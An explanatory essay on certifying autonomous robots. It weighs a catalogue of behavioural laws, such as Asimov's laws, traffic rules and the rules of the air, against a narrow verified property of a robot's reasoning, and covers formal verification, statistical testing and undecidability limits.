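# Certifying a robot against a catalogue of behavioural laws or against one narrow property of its reasoning

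## What a robot certificate can claim

Robot certification is a decision by an authorised body, based on evidence, that a robot meets stated requirements. Many of these requirements are physical, such as how hard the arm can press or how quickly the wheels stop. If the robot selects its own actions, the body must also decide what to certify about its behaviour. It could certify that the robot obeys a whole list of rules, such as traffic law, the rules of the air or the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. It could instead certify a single precise statement about how the robot makes decisions, for example that it never chooses an action it believes will harm a person. The list covers much more of what the public cares about, but it is much harder to make precise and to test.

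### Certification, verification and validation

*Certification*, an entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's lexicon, defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a person, product, process or service meets specific requirements. The third party need not have written the requirements. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many robot standards but issues no certificates, and its *conformity assessment* page refers readers to outside certification bodies.

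Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, distinguish regulations, standards and certification. Regulations are rules and laws set by an acknowledged authority. Standards are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies, which they call a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a negotiation in which an applicant offers evidence to convince a legal authority that it has dealt with the relevant safety requirements. A mathematical proof about a robot is therefore one item of evidence, never the certificate itself.

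A driving licence certifies that an examiner watched a person drive for less than an hour and found that she met a syllabus. To *verify* is to check the candidate against the syllabus as written, such as whether she stopped at the red light. To *validate* is to check the syllabus itself. If the test never includes a dark, wet road, a candidate can pass every item and still be unfit for the driving she will actually do. NASA draws the same distinction in engineering, where verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". In practice, verifiers collect evidence for every "shall" sentence in the requirements document, while validators put the system in its intended environment and compare what it does with what its users expected.

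A program can apply its ethical rule as written and still produce a result nobody wants. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart-home program from their own work that follows the principle of double effect. One condition of the principle is that a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. The model assigned −1 to having the lights on, because that consumes resources, and +10 to people being safe. If a fire broke out at night, people would need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on would then be a bad consequence that served as the means to their safety, so the principle ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher think that many people reading the model beforehand would have missed this problem, so they do not accept that a sign-off by the people affected makes verification unnecessary.

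The licence also rests on unstated assumptions. Fisher and colleagues point out that licensing takes common sense and self-preservation for granted in people, whereas an assessor of software would have to consider them explicitly. Even the written exam does not carry over to software, because a program could store every answer and be unable to apply any of them. The exam works on people because their memory is limited and they have to reason their way to some of the answers.

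According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017), a certificate for a tool confirms that the manufacturer took the necessary steps to avoid or minimise foreseeable risks, while a certificate for a person in a position of responsibility depends on testing their understanding and skill. A robot that makes its own decisions falls between these two cases and fits neither well.

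### Two claims about one robot

Suppose a manufacturer wants a certificate for a robot that carries tea to the residents of a care home.

The certifying body could state that the robot obeys a rule catalogue, a list of laws or rules for its behaviour as a whole. The robot conforms to the catalogue if it obeys every rule in every situation the certificate covers. Those situations make up the operating domain, which could, for example, be limited to certain corridors and a certain speed, and exclude stairs and the kitchen.

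The best-known catalogue is Asimov's, which first appeared in his 1942 story "Runaround". In paraphrase:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, so long as this conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

Asimov later put a "Zeroth Law" about humanity as a whole ahead of his three laws. He wrote the laws for fiction, and many of the stories are about a robot that applies them with odd results. Charisi and colleagues note that Asimov argued their shortcomings at length. Researchers use them anyway because they are short, familiar and already ranked. Dennis and Fisher describe them as a "test code of ethics" for a robot that could step in when a person was walking towards danger, and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes both the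 three-law and the four-law version among its "constitutions" for robots. They suit the tea robot because a reader can keep all of them in mind at once, which nobody can do with traffic law.

Alternatively, the body could state that the robot *never chooses an action it believes will harm a person*. This is a narrow reasoning property, a precise statement about how the robot chooses given what it believes. It doesn't cover whether the robot follows orders or protects itself, require it to rescue anyone, or determine what happens in the corridor.

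Neither the First Law nor the narrow property implies the other, even when both are about harm. A resident might be sitting on the floor behind a laundry trolley, hidden from the robot's sensors, when the robot pushes the trolley aside and bruises her. The robot has broken the First Law by injuring a human being, but the narrow property still holds because the robot did not believe anyone was there. In another case, the robot detects a resident in its path, expects to hit her, and drives on, but she steps out of the way. The robot has violated the narrow property, although on a plain reading it has kept the First Law's ban on injury because nobody was hurt.

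Asimov had noted the gap in his novel *The Naked Sun*, where a detective points out that robots can break the laws without knowing it. For instance, a robot might follow an order to put something into a person's food, unaware that it is poison. The detective rewords the First Law to forbid only harm the robot knows about, which brings it close to the narrow property, though he keeps the duty to prevent harm.

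Fisher and colleagues describe the distinction as the difference between *what* a system did and *why*, using the example of two cars that break the speed limit. One has a wrong belief about the limit, and the other believes that speeding for a moment is the only way to avoid an accident. They add that German law, when they wrote, allowed no exception to the limit even in life-threatening situations. A check against that law would therefore record the same offence for both cars, although an engineer trying to fix them would start in quite different places.

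Aviation already relies on an unproven assumption similar to the narrow claim. Fisher, Dennis and Webster observe that safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information and capabilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examine the pilot's choices further. This has to remain an assumption for a human pilot, but a robot's decision-making program can be inspected, at least if its designers have built it in the right way.

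### Three parts, three kinds of evidence

The layout that makes inspection possible is common in robots, unmanned aircraft and satellites. Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide such a system into three parts. An *agent* makes the discrete choices, such as which room to visit next or whether to wait. *Continuous control* turns a choice into motion by steering and adjusting speed. The *hardware* consists of the sensors, motors and everything else that interacts physically with the world. In the tea robot, the agent chooses "go to room 4" and passes the task to continuous control. The agent then monitors progress and makes no further decisions until something new happens, such as a blocked corridor or a fault.

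Each part needs a different kind of evidence. Engineers test the hardware physically in real surroundings, because a proof cannot establish how the brakes will behave on a wet floor. For continuous control, they combine mathematical analysis with tests in simulation. They might prove, for example, that a path-planning method always reaches its target under stated conditions. For the agent, they can use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification written in formal logic. The usual method is model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a model of the program (or, in the work of Fisher, Dennis and Webster, of the program itself) and checks the property on each one. If a run violates the property, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

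Exhaustive checking is feasible for the agent because the agent rarely works with raw sensor values such as "1.37 metres". It receives alerts that are either on or off, such as an alert that something has come closer than a threshold. Ten such alerts give 1,024 combinations at any one moment, which a computer can check easily, although the number grows as the checker follows them through time. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so no one can list all their possible values.

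Charisi and colleagues doubt that anyone will formally verify a complete, complex system, because such systems are so large and some components, such as learned ones, contain no explicit rules to reason about. They expect proofs about core parts to be combined with testing, which is less exhaustive but can cover many more scenarios. This gives designers a reason to separate the part they want to verify from the rest. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) puts the robot's ethical reasoning in a component separate from the rest of its control, so that the reasoning is straightforward to verify.

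The narrow claim about the tea robot concerns only the agent. The claim that the robot obeys Asimov's laws depends on all three parts, because to avoid injuring anyone, the robot needs an agent that chooses well, a control part that steers where the agent directs, and brakes that hold.

### Beliefs, plans and four logical signs

A statement about what a robot "believes" has a definite meaning only if the robot's program represents beliefs explicitly. A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent is such a program. Its beliefs are its stored information about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Each of these psychological terms refers to data that an inspector can read.

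Programmers write such an agent largely as a set of plans. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use the example of an agent that goes shopping for food; a plan for the tea robot in the same notation could look like this:

```
Goal(deliver_tea) : Belief(cup_on_tray), Belief(corridor_clear)
    <- Goal(reach_room_4),
       Action(set_down_cup),
       +Belief(tea_delivered).
```

The top line lets the agent use the plan if it has the goal of delivering tea and believes that there is a cup on the tray and that the corridor is clear. The agent then adopts the goal of reaching room 4. Once there, it tells the control part to set the cup down, then adds the belief that it has delivered the tea.

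The plan requires the agent to *believe* that the corridor is clear, but that does not guarantee that it is. If a resident is lying on the floor behind a trolley, the agent will still believe the corridor is clear until a sensor detects her. After an accident, though, an investigator with a record of the agent's beliefs could tell whether it wrongly believed the corridor was clear or went ahead despite correctly believing that it was blocked.

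To state properties of agents exactly, verifiers use a logic with signs for time and for the agent's states. Four of them matter most here, with *p* standing for any statement:

- □*p*: always *p*, at every moment from now on
- ◇*p*: eventually *p*, at some moment to come
- B*p*: the agent believes *p*
- I*p*: the agent intends *p*

Two ordinary logical signs join them: ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". One property that Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified, for an agent in charge of a satellite, uses the whole set:

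□(B ¬on_path → ◇ I on_path)

The formula means that whenever the agent believes the satellite is off its path, it will eventually intend to get back on. No proof about the agent could establish □ on_path, the claim that the satellite is always on its path, because a broken fuel line can vent and push the satellite off course whatever the agent decides. Such a proof could not even show that the agent always *believes* it is on the path. It could show how the agent responds to the belief that it is not, but whether the satellite then gets back depends on the thrusters.

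### The trade-off

For the tea robot, the two claims compare as follows.

| | Catalogue claim | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|
| What it says | The robot obeys these laws | The robot never chooses an action it believes will harm a person |
| What it is about | Conduct as a whole, including results, across the operating domain | The agent's choices, given its beliefs |
| How precise it is | Only as precise as the vaguest word in the catalogue ("harm", "inaction", "conflict") | One sentence of logic, once the designers have fixed which beliefs count as beliefs about harm |
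| What evidence it needs | Proof for the agent, analysis and simulation for control, physical tests for hardware, and an argument that joins them | Model checking of the agent |
| What it leaves out | Why the robot acted as it did; anything outside the operating domain | Whether the beliefs are true; whether control and hardware carry out the choice; orders; harm the robot could have prevented |

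The claims in both columns assume a definition of "harm", which has to be settled through validation. If the designers of the tea robot define harm as a collision, they can prove the narrow claim and collect excellent evidence for the catalogue claim, but the robot may still hand a scalding cup to someone whose hands shake.

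## Writing a catalogue of laws so that it can be checked

Drivers must keep a safe distance, but they judge for themselves what is safe on a wet evening. If a driver misjudges it, a court can decide afterwards whether she broke the law. A program that checks a robot against a catalogue of rules needs each rule to be either true or false at every moment of every run. To turn laws into such rules, engineers have to select the relevant laws, define their terms, set thresholds, add exceptions, rank the rules and look for conflicts between them. Each step changes the law a little, so the catalogue that a robot is shown to obey may differ from the one the public had in mind.

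Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalized traffic rules for German motorways. They collected passages from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could still check it, then defined its building blocks (such as "is in the same lane as") and combined them into a logical formula. They think traffic law is imprecise so that courts can judge cases when evidence is missing. Because an autonomous car records the traffic around it, they think an exact version now makes sense.

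### Selecting the rules

Engineers usually formalise a small part of a legal code. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules in the literature. One earlier project, described in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), covered three German overtaking rules. The motorway paper by Maierhofer and colleagues presents nine rules, including ones on safe distance, reversing and the emergency lane, and evaluates its formalised rules on recorded data from more than 2,500 vehicles. Formalising rules is slow because, as Manas (2023) points out, it takes people who know both the domain and the logic. Some researchers have tried using a language model to do the translation. One example is TR2MTL, a 2024 framework listed in the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception,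 Prediction, and Planning* (2025).

The rules that matter most for safety can be among the harder ones to write. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) cites German accident figures for 2019. Following too closely caused 16.1% of car accidents and inappropriate speed 10.8%, and the paper describes both as fairly simple to prevent. Mistakes over priority caused 17.6%, and manoeuvres such as turning and reversing another 18.9%. These happen mainly at junctions, where the rules are more numerous and more complex.

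Maierhofer and colleagues state that, to make junctions manageable, they left out pedestrians, cyclists, crossings, buses, rail vehicles and police officers' signals, and assumed that the car has a clear view. A car could obey every formula in their set and still hit a cyclist, so a certificate based on such a set would have to list the omissions as well as the rules.

### Three rules of the air

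Unmanned aircraft have to match the behaviour of piloted ones, which is difficult to specify. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore started from the Rules of the Air, which describe how pilots should behave, and chose what they call a very small subset. They wrote an agent to control the aircraft in a simulated environment, where a sensor unit, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller sent it information. They then translated three rules into logic and model-checked the agent against them.

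**Head-on approach.** If two aircraft are flying straight towards each other and might collide, "each shall alter its course to the right".

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

**Turns near an aerodrome.** An aircraft near an aerodrome must "make all turns to the left" unless told otherwise.

□(B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise → ¬B direction(right))

**Taxi clearance.** A pilot needs permission to taxi on an aerodrome's "apron or the maneuvering area".

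□(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

The head-on formula omits the original rule's condition that there be a danger of collision. Read literally, it requires a right turn for anything the agent believes is approaching, including a balloon far below, unless the sensor unit filters out such cases before it raises the alert. It also leaves out the second aircraft, although the original rule requires both to turn. Finally, it replaces the required action with a belief about direction, so an agent that already believed its direction was to the right would satisfy the formula without changing course.

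The aerodrome rule requires left turns, but its formula only rules out a belief that the aircraft's direction is to the right, so an agent with no belief about its direction would pass. The formula also reduces the rule's exception to a yes-or-no belief, toldOtherwise. Once the agent holds that belief, the formula stops restricting its turns and does not require it to do what the controller said.

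This formula even differs slightly from the English version that Fisher, Dennis and Webster give for it. The English condition is that the agent *believes it has not been told* otherwise, while the formula requires only that the agent *does not believe it has been told* otherwise. If the radio is dead and the agent has no belief either way, the formula forbids a right turn but the English version does not.

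The taxi formula omits the apron and the manoeuvring area, which makes it stricter than the original. It is also more lenient in one way, because an agent that mistakes another aircraft's clearance for its own can taxi without permission and still satisfy the formula.

Every term in the three formulas has a B in front of it, so the model checker established only that the agent's beliefs about its own conduct fit its beliefs about the situation. That makes the result closer to a narrow reasoning property than to a catalogue claim, although the proof starts from a rule book and Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe it as showing that the agent follows the rules. Evidence about the sensors and the controls would be needed to show that the aircraft is turning right when its agent believes it is.

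### Defining "harm" and "through inaction"

The "harm" in Asimov's First Law is much harder to define than taxi clearance. According to Charisi and colleagues, a program can implement such a general term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation, because its meaning depends on context and nobody can provide for every context.

The reduction can be drastic. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a specialist in rescue robots recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding heat sources, so it would presumably have avoided a radiator too.

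Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made a more careful attempt for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. One of their examples is a software agent that has orders to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Weld and Etzioni replaced "harm" with two kinds of constraint on a condition *C*:

- dont-disturb(*C*) forbids the agent to make *C* false at any point.
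- restore(*C*) allows the agent to make *C* false for a while, provided that it makes *C* true again by the end.

Let *W*₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and *Wⱼ* the state after its *j*-th action. A plan with *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n*,

if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *Wⱼ*.

When *C* is a general condition, such as "this file exists", the test applies to each file separately. For restore(*C*), only the final state *Wₙ* counts, and the agent may leave *C* false if its goal requires it. Direct orders therefore override restore constraints, while dont-disturb constraints override orders.

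In the disk example, the constraint is that every file must either exist or have a copy on tape. If a plan would delete a paper that has no copy, the planner can either add a step to archive the paper first or reject the deletion. The check runs in polynomial time, so the time it takes grows at a manageable rate as the constraints and effects get longer.

This definition of harm depends on the situation when the order arrived. If the condition for the tea robot is that a resident is upright, the robot may not knock over anyone who was standing when it set off. If a resident was already lying on the floor, the constraint does not require the robot to do anything for her, so it can deliver the tea to room 4 and leave her on the floor.

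The definition does have a logical advantage. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of ordinary behavioural constraints is consistent, but any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, as Weld and Etzioni note. A robot that does nothing disturbs nothing, so it satisfies them all. However, the First Law also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction, so a robot cannot rely on doing nothing to satisfy that law.

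Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would try to stop a person from harming herself. They saw several problems with this. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might start tidying up while someone is still working. They expected users to find the behaviour "extremely annoying". An agent with incomplete information might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

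Even the half of the law that Weld and Etzioni formalised depends on strong assumptions. The agent must have complete and correct information at the start, nothing else may change the world, and every action must have a predictable result. None of these holds in a corridor with residents in it. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right formalisation, and they asked how to weaken the assumptions.

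### Setting thresholds

A checker may need a number even when everyone agrees on what a term means. In the motorway paper, a safe distance is one that prevents a collision even if the vehicles ahead suddenly stop. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h, and the rear driver or program takes half a second to react. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 15 metres, the distance it covers before it starts to brake. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres instead of 56.25, so the required gap grows by 11.25 metres to 26.25. The law is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the assumed braking rates in effect decides what it requires.

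The motorway rules contain many such choices. Maierhofer and colleagues need an acceleration threshold to define "abrupt" braking and a time limit for restoring a safe gap after another car cuts in. Linear temporal logic, often used for such rules, can express that something happens *eventually* but cannot directly express *within three seconds*. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore use metric temporal logic, which attaches a time interval to each temporal operator.

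A threshold also creates a sharp line where the law had none. If a formula can only be true or false, a gap one centimetre too short violates it just as much as a gap twenty metres too short. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, some researchers use signal temporal logic to measure how well a car satisfies a rule. This gives an engineer more information, but a certifying body would still have to decide what shortfall to accept.

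### Writing in exceptions

Some exceptions are unavoidable. If another car cuts in too closely, the car behind can't restore a safe gap instantly. In simplified form, the motorway formula is:

□(sameLane ∧ inFront ∧ ¬recentCutIn → safeDistance)

Here recentCutIn means that the other car began to cut in within the last *t* seconds. The exception is reasonable, but for the first *t* seconds after a cut-in begins, the formula sets no minimum distance from that car.

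The rule about passing on the right shows how exceptions multiply. A car may not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to its left. Maierhofer and colleagues add three exceptions:

- The traffic on the left is in a queue, moving slowly or congested, and the car is going only slightly faster.
- A broad lane marking separates the two vehicles.
- The car is on an access ramp, and the vehicle on the main carriageway is not in a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion.

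A short prohibition now depends on what counts as a queue, slow-moving traffic, congestion and "slightly" faster. Each term needs its own definition and threshold, and the car needs sensors that can detect what the term describes.

Outside traffic law, a care robot would need rules about privacy, dignity and custom. Researchers call these SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). Suppose the tea robot must leave the room when a resident asks it to, unless she has fallen, in which case it must stay until help comes. The designers then add a rule that it must wait outside if she is undressed. If a resident falls while changing her clothes, the robot must both stay in the room and wait outside. A long list can also contain redundant rules, which other rules already imply. These can cause problems when someone amends one rule and forgets the other.

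### Ranking the rules

Ranking is the usual way to settle such clashes. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* describes work on overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, that resolved conflicts by giving the rules priorities. For German junctions, Maierhofer and colleagues gave 16 traffic signs priority values from 0 to 5. A sign's value can depend on whether the driver goes left, straight on or right. A car that goes straight on along a priority road has a value of 5, one at a give-way sign has 2, and one at a stop sign has 1. The car with the higher value goes first.

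Putting numbers in a traffic rule does not help when cars have equal claims to go first. Maierhofer and colleagues note that in some countries, cars that all reach an uncontrolled junction at the same moment may have no determinable right of way. Human drivers resolve this by waving each other through, which is difficult to express in a formula.

A ranking written in words can be ambiguous even when it sounds simple. Charisi and colleagues describe a policy that Germany's transport ministry had announced for car designers, under which "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". This presumably means that a car should hit a fence rather than a person, but if "precedence" refers to what the car must prevent first, the rule means the opposite. They also observe that anyone who picks a specific set of ethical principles has to settle long-standing philosophical disputes ad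 hoc.

If the catalogue is ranked, a robot may break a lower rule to keep a higher one, so the certifying body can no longer certify that it obeys every rule in every situation. The body can certify only that the robot never breaks a rule unless a higher-ranked rule requires it. To check this, the body needs to know which rules applied when the robot broke one.

### Looking for conflicts

Some conflicts are visible in the formulas. Suppose an aircraft is turning near an aerodrome, has received no special instructions, and detects an object approaching head-on. The head-on formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is to the right, and the aerodrome formula requires it not to believe this. An agent can therefore pass both checks only if it never holds all the triggering beliefs at once.

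Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain "changing heading" as turning *as part of navigation*, which may resolve the conflict. If a turn to avoid a collision doesn't count as navigation, the aerodrome formula does not apply during such a turn, and avoiding the collision takes priority. That is surely the sensible order, but none of the formulas states it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster do remark that verification can expose inconsistencies within the rules.

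*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) translates each traffic rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached. It proposes running the automata in parallel to search systematically for rules that could conflict.

Other conflicts depend on the physical situation, and even a single law can produce one. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The hole was virtual, a 60-centimetre square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. Other robots, which stood in for people, could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and they headed straight for it.

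Every half-second, the rescuing robot simulated its actions ten seconds ahead and estimated the danger to itself and to the others. The paper's worked example scores danger as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If all the actions left the person equally safe, the robot chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose the one least dangerous for the person. In the example, three of the four actions let the person fall, so the robot chooses the fourth, which leads to a collision with her.

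This already resolves one conflict inside the First Law. The robot risks injuring a person, which the first half of the law forbids, so that its inaction does not let her come to greater harm. In every run with one "person" in the arena, the robot drove into the "person's" path, and the "person" swerved away from the hole.

Winfield and colleagues then added a second "person", at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post that the robot clearly had time to save one, but sometimes dithered. It started towards one, noticed the other, changed direction and reached neither in time.

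The team had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between the two. Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule, and the team also wanted to test a balanced dilemma. A reader of the post replied with a passage from Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots settle an exact tie at random and then stick to their choice. Sticking to the choice is probably more useful than choosing at random, because this robot lost time by switching.

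Nobody could have found this conflict by reading the First Law. The two duties were compatible in the three runs where the robot happened to save the first "person" very quickly. Whether a robot can fulfil both depends on its speed, where the people are and when it notices them. A body certifying conformance to the First Law would have to examine those conditions as well as the text.

### When a robot should break a rule

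Even a consistent catalogue can require the wrong thing. One of the nine motorway formulas bans U-turns and reversing:

□(¬makesUTurn ∧ ¬reverses)

The formula contains no exceptions. Suppose that a car has stopped in traffic and someone is trapped between its front bumper and the vehicle ahead. The car violates the formula if it reverses half a metre to free him and conforms if it stays where it is. A manufacturer whose certificate depends on strict conformance therefore has a reason to build a car that would not reverse in this situation.

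*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* holds that an autonomous system may, in exceptional circumstances, break legal or professional rules to save a life. The paper calls for verifying that the system breaks rules *only* for justifiable ethical reasons, which is different from verifying that it never breaks them.

A defender of strict conformance can reply that the rule was badly written. If reversing is right when someone is trapped, the catalogue should include that exception, so that the robot can obey every rule and still save the person. This reply has considerable merit. The formulas for safe distance and for passing on the right already contain exceptions, and writing exceptions down makes the designers decide in advance and lets lawyers and the public object.

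It is hard to choose how general to make the exception. One that covers a person trapped in front of a stationary car is fairly easy to check, but it does not cover other emergencies, such as a fire or a vehicle rolling backwards down a slope. The designers can keep adding cases, each with its own terms, thresholds and possible conflicts, but they will never know that the list is complete. The broader exception "unless this is necessary to save a life" covers every emergency, but "necessary" is as open a term as "harm", so the robot has to make the judgement that formalisation was supposed to settle in advance.

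A general exception also makes perception errors more dangerous. A car that mistakes a plastic bag for a trapped person may reverse towards the motorcyclist behind it, whereas a flat ban on reversing would have kept it where it was. The certifying body would then need to know what the car believed when it broke the rule, and whether that belief would have justified reversing.

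## Gathering evidence that a robot obeys the whole catalogue

Suppose the care home and the manufacturer have agreed on a catalogue of 40 rules for the tea robot. It must stop for anyone with a walking frame, knock before it enters a room, stay with a resident who has fallen, and so on. Suppose also that each rule is precise enough that the robot is either obeying or breaking it at every moment. The certifying body needs evidence that the robot obeys all 40 rules throughout its operating domain. This evidence can come from staged tests, simulation, records of real use and mathematical proof.

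### What each kind of evidence covers

In a scenario test, examiners stage a situation for the real robot and watch what it does. They might park a laundry trolley in the corridor and ask an actor to sit on the floor behind it. The test involves the real sensors, brakes and floor, so it can reveal faults that no model contains. But it covers only a situation the examiners thought of, and it is slow. If each test takes ten minutes, a team can run 48 in an eight-hour day.

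A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight, including ones in which the robot hits somebody. But the simulated robot may behave differently from the real one. For example, it never skids on a wet floor if the simulator doesn't include wet floors. Examiners therefore have to compare a sample of simulated runs with real ones before they can count the other simulated runs as evidence.

Records of real use include situations that nobody thought of, but residents bear the consequences of any mistakes while the records accumulate, and somebody has to notice each violation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the largest such records. Its software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration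 (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA opened its investigation of the school bus incident because of a single media report, and it had no incident reports from the manufacturer. Given the mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

A proof can cover every run of a model, including runs that no tester would think to stage. But a proof of the walking-frame rule, like the proofs for the rules of the air, would cover only the agent. Examiners would still need tests to measure how often the camera mistakes a frame for a chair and how far the robot rolls after the order to stop.

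### Counting trials for 40 rules

Take the walking-frame rule alone. A trial is one occasion on which the rule applies, and a failure is an occasion on which the robot breaks it. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The examiners want enough trials that a robot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

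If a robot completes about 3,000 trials without a failure, examiners can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. To allow for one failure, they need about 4,700 trials for the same bound.

The remaining 5% matters more when there are 40 rules. Suppose the robot breaks every one of them in 1 trial out of 1,000. On average, two of the 40 tests would still come out clean, and if the tests are independent of each other, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The examiners can keep the overall risk of a false bound at 5% by dividing it among the rules, which leaves 0.125% for each:

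*n* ≥ ln(0.05 / 40) / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,682

For all 40 bounds to hold together, each rule thus needs about 6,700 clean trials. If each trial tests only one rule, the total is about 267,000 trials, which would take the team that runs 48 a day about 22 years of working days.

The examiners could test the whole catalogue with much less work by watching ordinary deliveries, but they would learn almost nothing about the rules that rarely apply. Suppose they count a failure whenever the robot breaks any rule. After 3,000 deliveries without a failure, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the robot breaks a rule in fewer than 1 delivery in 1,000. But if a resident falls during one delivery in 10,000, the robot could leave every fallen resident on the floor and still meet that bound. To learn how the robot responds to falls, the examiners need trials that include them.

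A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters is not very demanding. A robot that meets someone with a walking frame 50 times a day could still fail to stop about once every 20 days. To show that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in a million, the examiners would need about 3 million trials without a failure for that rule alone.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and drawn from real use. Running the same simulation twice with the same settings adds no evidence, and 3,000 tests with one actor in one corridor provide much less evidence than 3,000 different encounters. If the examiners test only in a bright corridor, the bound holds only for bright corridors. A software update is also a problem, because the trials tested the old program. Engineers may have good reasons to think that the old results remain valid after a small change, but those reasons come from understanding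 the program, not from the trial statistics.

### Rules that interfere with each other

A robot can pass a separate test for every rule and still fail when two rules apply at once, as when a resident falls while changing her clothes. Forty rules make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. Testing each pair 3,000 times takes 2.3 million trials, and about 7.5 million are needed for all 780 bounds to hold together. There are also 9,880 groups of three rules.

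Most pairs of rules will never interfere. A rule about the temperature of the tea has little to do with one about lift doors, so engineers can rule out many pairs by reading the formulas, or search for conflicts by computer before staging any tests. They must also examine the program, because two rules that have nothing in common on paper may depend on the same camera or the same prediction of where a person will walk. An update that changes that prediction may create a conflict even though neither rule has changed.

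### Why no general checker exists

Since trials can cover so little, a certifying body might prefer to check the program itself. However, several theorems rule out the ideal tool for this, one that could take any robot's program and correctly report whether the robot will always obey the catalogue.

They build on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every *non-trivial* property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

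Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applied Rice's theorem to agents:

1. An agent acts and receives an input, over and over. The record of its actions and inputs so far is a *history*.
2. A set of rules divides all possible histories into good and bad ones.
3. Some histories are bad, but an agent whose history is good always has an action available that keeps it good.
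4. It follows that some agents always stay within the rules and others do not, so obeying the rules is a non-trivial property.
5. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it has this property.

The third step needs a small correction. As Jilk writes the condition, the good action may depend on the input that comes after it. For example, a rule might require the robot to call a coin toss correctly before the coin lands. A good call exists for either outcome, but no robot can always make it. Every robot breaks this rule sooner or later, so a checker that always answers "no" is correct. The argument works if some action stays good whatever input follows, as it does for rules that judge only the action and what came before it.

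Robots also differ from the programs that Rice had in mind, because they never finish and have to respond to each input in limited time. van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, therefore gave a separate proof for robots. Applied to the tea robot, the construction goes as follows:

1. Take a tea robot that obeys all 40 rules, and any computer program *M*.
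2. Make the robot run *M* in the background, 100 steps in each cycle of sensing, planning and acting, so that its deliveries never stall.
3. If *M* ever stops, switch the robot to a mode in which it breaks a rule.
4. The robot now obeys the catalogue for ever if, and only if, *M* never stops.

A checker that was right about every robot would be right about this one for any *M*, and would therefore solve the halting problem. The checker has to cover this robot even though no manufacturer would want to build it, because it is meant to work for all robots.

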